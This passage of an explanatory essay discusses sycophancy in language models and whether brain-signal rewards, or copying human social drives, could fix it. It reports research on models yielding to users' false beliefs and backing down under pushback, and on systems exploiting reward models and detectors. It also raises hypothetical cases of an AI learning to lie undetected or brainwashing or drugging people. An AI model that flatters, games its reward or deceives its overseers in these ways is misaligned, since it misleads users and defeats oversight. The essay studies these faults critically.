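They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the simple case above, a penalty equal to the gap keeps agreement at 20%. But agreement is hard to detect reliably, because an answer can endorse a belief through the selection of what to mention. The system may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

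Approval doesn't fully explain sycophancy, however, because models show it before any preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models that had only learned to predict text to finished assistants. When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, every base model's answers moved towards it, and they moved further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

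Backing down in conversation had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up its answer more often than its base model did, including versions that had been trained only on example answers and not yet on preferences. A perfect measure of human approval, from the brain or anywhere else, would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved.

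### Whether a brain signal would cure these faults

Shapira and colleagues' result holds for any reward, including one that comes from a brain. What matters is whether agreeing answers get more of it than correcting ones. For the anterior insula, most of the competing accounts suggest that they would:

- If activity signals a worse-than-expected outcome, developers would train the system to lower it, and hearing that you are wrong is usually worse than you expected.
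- If it signals surprise, lowering it also favours agreement, because people are rarely surprised to hear that they are right.
- If it follows happiness, developers would train the system to raise it, and most people are happier when someone agrees with them.

These are guesses about how people would react, but they would be easy to check. Researchers could record people's responses to matched pairs of agreeing and correcting answers and calculate the difference between the two, as Shapira and colleagues did with reward models. None of the brain-signal training studies described earlier did this. The result might be worse than for ordinary ratings if the recordings came from users, because the person holding the false belief would also supply the reward.

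Proponents of using brain signals reply that many of these responses are involuntary and so harder to fake. This is a fair point about raters, since someone paid by the hour may click without reading or pick the answer they think the company wants. An automatic response could reveal that they weren't interested or weren't convinced.

Involuntary signals protect developers against people who misreport their feelings, but not against a system that learns to produce those feelings directly. When a system flatters someone who enjoys it, the pleasure is genuine. Relying on involuntary signals may also remove a safeguard, since a rater who notices the flattery can mark an answer down despite having enjoyed it. The decoder in the virtual-reality glove experiment used less than a second of EEG per grasp, which leaves little time to reconsider a first reaction.

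Something other than the answer can also cause an involuntary response. Byrnes notes that people can get a burst of reward just by thinking, for example when they realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. If that happens while they are reading the answer, the AI system is rewarded for it.

Predicting brain responses with a second model, as Donoso suggests, would combine the faults of human affect and learned reward models. The predictor would copy people's weakness for flattery, and it would stay fixed between updates, so a system could exploit it as the apologising system exploited its reward model. Using brain signals only to flag answers for review avoids most of these problems, and the best answers to flag may be those that people rate highly while showing signs of discomfort.

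### Borrowing the design instead of the recordings

Byrnes thinks AI developers should work out how people's reward systems are built and write something similar into the AI, rather than record those systems' output. In another essay, *Social drives 1*, Byrnes defines reward as a signal inside the brain, not a physical thing in the world. On this view, the useful question is what sort of internal signal makes a person care about others.

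An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives an outside account of the theory, which divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning is for.

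Concepts like "colleague" and "insult" are learned, so the steering subsystem can't have them built in. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors each learn to predict a particular innate reaction from whatever the person is currently thinking. For example, a baby laughs when tickled because it senses slight danger while being basically safe. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this reaction could later connect laughter to an awkward joke at work.

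The insula is part of the cortex, so under this division it belongs to the learning subsystem. If Byrnes is right, recordings from the insula would capture something the person has learned, at least one step away from the circuits that generate the reward.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) picks out two drives as worth adapting. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when they believe a friend feels good. Approval Reward makes them feel good when they believe someone they admire thinks well of them. It develops into pride, including pride in being honest when nobody is watching. Byrnes would leave out the corresponding drives to see enemies suffer and to provoke them.

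Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside the AI. Punishing a system for lying with such a reward is the same as punishing it for getting caught, so he expects a sufficiently capable system to learn to lie undetected. A reward read from a human brain would have the same weakness, because the brain doesn't react to a lie that the person hasn't noticed. Byrnes thinks human social drives are different because they respond partly to a person's own thoughts. A comparable reward for an AI system could respond to its thoughts about deceiving someone, whether or not the deception would succeed.

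Byrnes raises many of the objections himself. Sympathy Reward alone would give a powerful AI a reason to keep everyone permanently drugged and blissful, and an AI that just wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it. These are extreme versions of the problem with training on happiness or approval, so borrowing the brain's design doesn't automatically solve it. Byrnes hopes that pride in honesty and respect for other people's wishes would restrain the desire to make people blissful, but doesn't know how strong each drive would need to be.

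Byrnes expects an AI that learns from people's approval to learn "coming across as honest" more easily than honesty, since people approve of both. He therefore favours a less direct route, in which the AI has an innate dislike of being confused and comes to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He admits that the plan sounds convoluted and that its mechanism is still unclear.

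Human decency might also depend on people having roughly equal power. Most people who are tempted to lie risk getting caught, but a far more capable AI might not. Byrnes argues that some people's principles survive without that risk, but only under the right conditions. The AI might also care about the wrong things. It might ignore people, much as people ignore bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

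The neuroscience is also unsettled. As supporting evidence, the Asterisk essay notes that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. It also cites a finding that dopamine neurons in young songbirds respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to copy, which shows that a reward can depend on a comparison made inside the brain. But nobody has worked out the circuits for human social drives in enough detail to copy them, and the essay suggests that doing so would take very large brain-mapping projects.

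Even a complete account might be of little use for today's chatbots. Byrnes is planning for a future kind of AI that learns continually from rewards, as the brain does, and expects language models to fall short of general intelligence. Byrnes accepts that if language models can reach it without such a design, the theory is of little use for AI safety.
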